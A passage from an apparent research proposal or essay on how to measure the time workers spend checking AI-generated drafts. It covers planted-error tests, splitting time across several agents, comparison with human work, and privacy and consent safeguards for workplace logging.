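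Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 tests per screener to tell good screeners from bad ones with a reliability of 0.7, and more when most screeners caught over 90 percent. A worker who checks 20 drafts a day, 3 percent of them with a planted error, would need about eight months to see 100 planted errors. The study would therefore provide little information about individuals, but 200 such workers would see 1,200 planted errors in two weeks, enough for a useful average.

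The kinds of error planted in a test also affect its results. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and several AI systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. People probably have similar trouble, since *For the record* reports that omissions from AI-drafted clinical notes may be particularly hard to spot. A test that only changed figures would therefore overstate how well the checking works.

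The number of planted errors should vary between drafts, and some drafts should have none. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put four in every copy, so it couldn't show whether the presence of other errors affects detection. Drafts without a planted error also show how often reviewers "correct" something that was right.

Researchers can also use planted errors to test experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong much more often than most workers would encounter, but the gap between the groups is a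 good reason to report detection rates separately by experience level.

Workers should agree beforehand to receive drafts with planted errors, without knowing when. As soon as a worker approves or corrects one of these drafts, the software should reveal the error and give her the clean version to check. Airport screeners similarly look at a bag again without the projected item. The software should also block the altered draft from leaving the test system. Errors in drug doses, payments or the security of live software are too dangerous to plant in real work and should be planted only in a simulation.

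Drafts with planted errors would add 3 minutes to the 22.5 minutes of daily checking (0.6 planted errors a day at five minutes each), so the analysis should leave these drafts out of the time totals. Planting errors could also make people more alert, because errors become more common. Giving some teams planted errors in 1 percent of drafts and others in 4 percent would show how large this effect is.

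### Several agents and other people's desks

Each minute should count only once in a worker's total, however many agents are running. If she reads one agent's code while another runs in the background, the minute counts as checking time for the first agent. If she looks back and forth between two agents, half the minute goes to each. Here is one hour with three agents, A, B and C.

| Minutes | What the worker does | How it counts |
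|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reads A's finished code | 20 checking for A |
| 10 | Watches B | 10 supervising for B |
| 6 | Looks back and forth between B and C | 3 supervising for each |
| 24 | Answers email while B and C run | Nothing |

Her verification time is 36 minutes.

Google's system already follows part of this rule. It groups actions on the same task into one session if they are no more than ten minutes apart, and it counts only actions the engineer starts, so an agent's own activity would not add to anyone's review time. But the log can't show how much of the six minutes went to B and how much to C, so the prompts should ask which agent the worker is attending to and allow "more than one" as an answer. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* (2020) also warns that logs tied to one code change can miss related work, such as database queries, which prompts would capture.

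Time spent planning with an agent or restricting what it may do should have its own category. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* put effort into planning partly to have less to review and repair later. Without this category, work that moved from the end of a task to the beginning would look like time saved.

To include the time of colleagues who receive AI work, the software can attach a random code to each AI draft and keep it when someone forwards or copies the text. When a colleague opens or edits a passage with that code, the software counts the minutes toward the team that produced the draft, in the period when the team produced it. Otherwise a team could appear to spend less time checking by passing on worse work. Four weeks is a reasonable limit for collecting these minutes, with a later audit of a small sample to find errors that surface afterward.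 The codes will be lost when people retype or print the text, so the prompts' question about who used the AI is a useful backup.

### Comparing with human work

Some tasks, again chosen at random, should go to people working without AI so that the study can calculate net verification time. Reviewers of this work would get the same prompts and planted errors. The difference in checking time between AI-generated and human work is a fair measure only if reviewers catch about the same share of errors in both.

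Reviewers may also spend longer on AI work because they expect it to be worse, as they did with code that Khojah and colleagues had labelled as AI-written. Hiding the source from a random half of the reviewers would separate the effect of this expectation from any real difference in difficulty. This won't always work, because an experienced reviewer may recognise a colleague's style.

Lijo recommends auditing the finished work from both groups without telling the auditors which is which. This would catch natural errors unlike the planted ones. It would also show whether the AI group saved time by letting more errors through.

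### Surveillance, consent and changed behaviour

A study that logs activity, sends prompts and plants errors collects the data a manager would need to monitor employees closely. Jaspan and colleagues set rules for Google's logs to prevent such monitoring. They don't collect what employees write, apart from things like file paths that the whole company can see. They encrypt the data, record who looks at it, delete individual records after three years, and report on individuals only with their consent. They also keep the data out of performance evaluations.

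Another of their rules is harder to reconcile with this study. For tools with mixed purposes, such as email, they avoid collecting information that would identify the task, but tracing AI drafts between colleagues requires this information. A compromise is to record only the AI draft's random code from the message.

The worker's computer can also do some of the calculation. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a well-being application, trained on the computer activity and daily check-ins of 17 knowledge workers, that produces its daily estimates on the user's device. A checking study could similarly calculate daily totals on each worker's computer and send only those to the researchers. The researchers could not then recalculate old data with a different rule for gaps, so some volunteers would have to share their detailed logs.

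Consent is a problem because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A university or another outside body could hold the data and not tell managers who declined. It should publish results only for groups large enough that nobody can work out an individual's figures. People who decline may check less carefully than volunteers, so the study should report how many declined and not claim that its results apply to them.

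Meyer and colleagues, who tested a self-monitoring tool for work, found that experience sampling made people more aware of what they were doing. A study that uses both logs and prompts can measure part of this effect. If the software randomly chooses which weeks each worker gets prompts, the logs will show whether she reviews for longer in those weeks. A rise from 30 logged minutes without prompts to 33 with them would suggest that prompts add about 10 percent to review time.

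Researchers can't use the logs this way to test whether logging changes behaviour, but many organisations already keep other records, such as the number of comments on each document. A jump in comments when the study begins would suggest that people are checking more carefully because someone is watching. Workers who believe that long reviews make them look diligent may also leave drafts open and occasionally move the mouse. Their logged minutes would rise, but they would report checking at fewer of the prompts, provided they trust the researchers enough to answer honestly.
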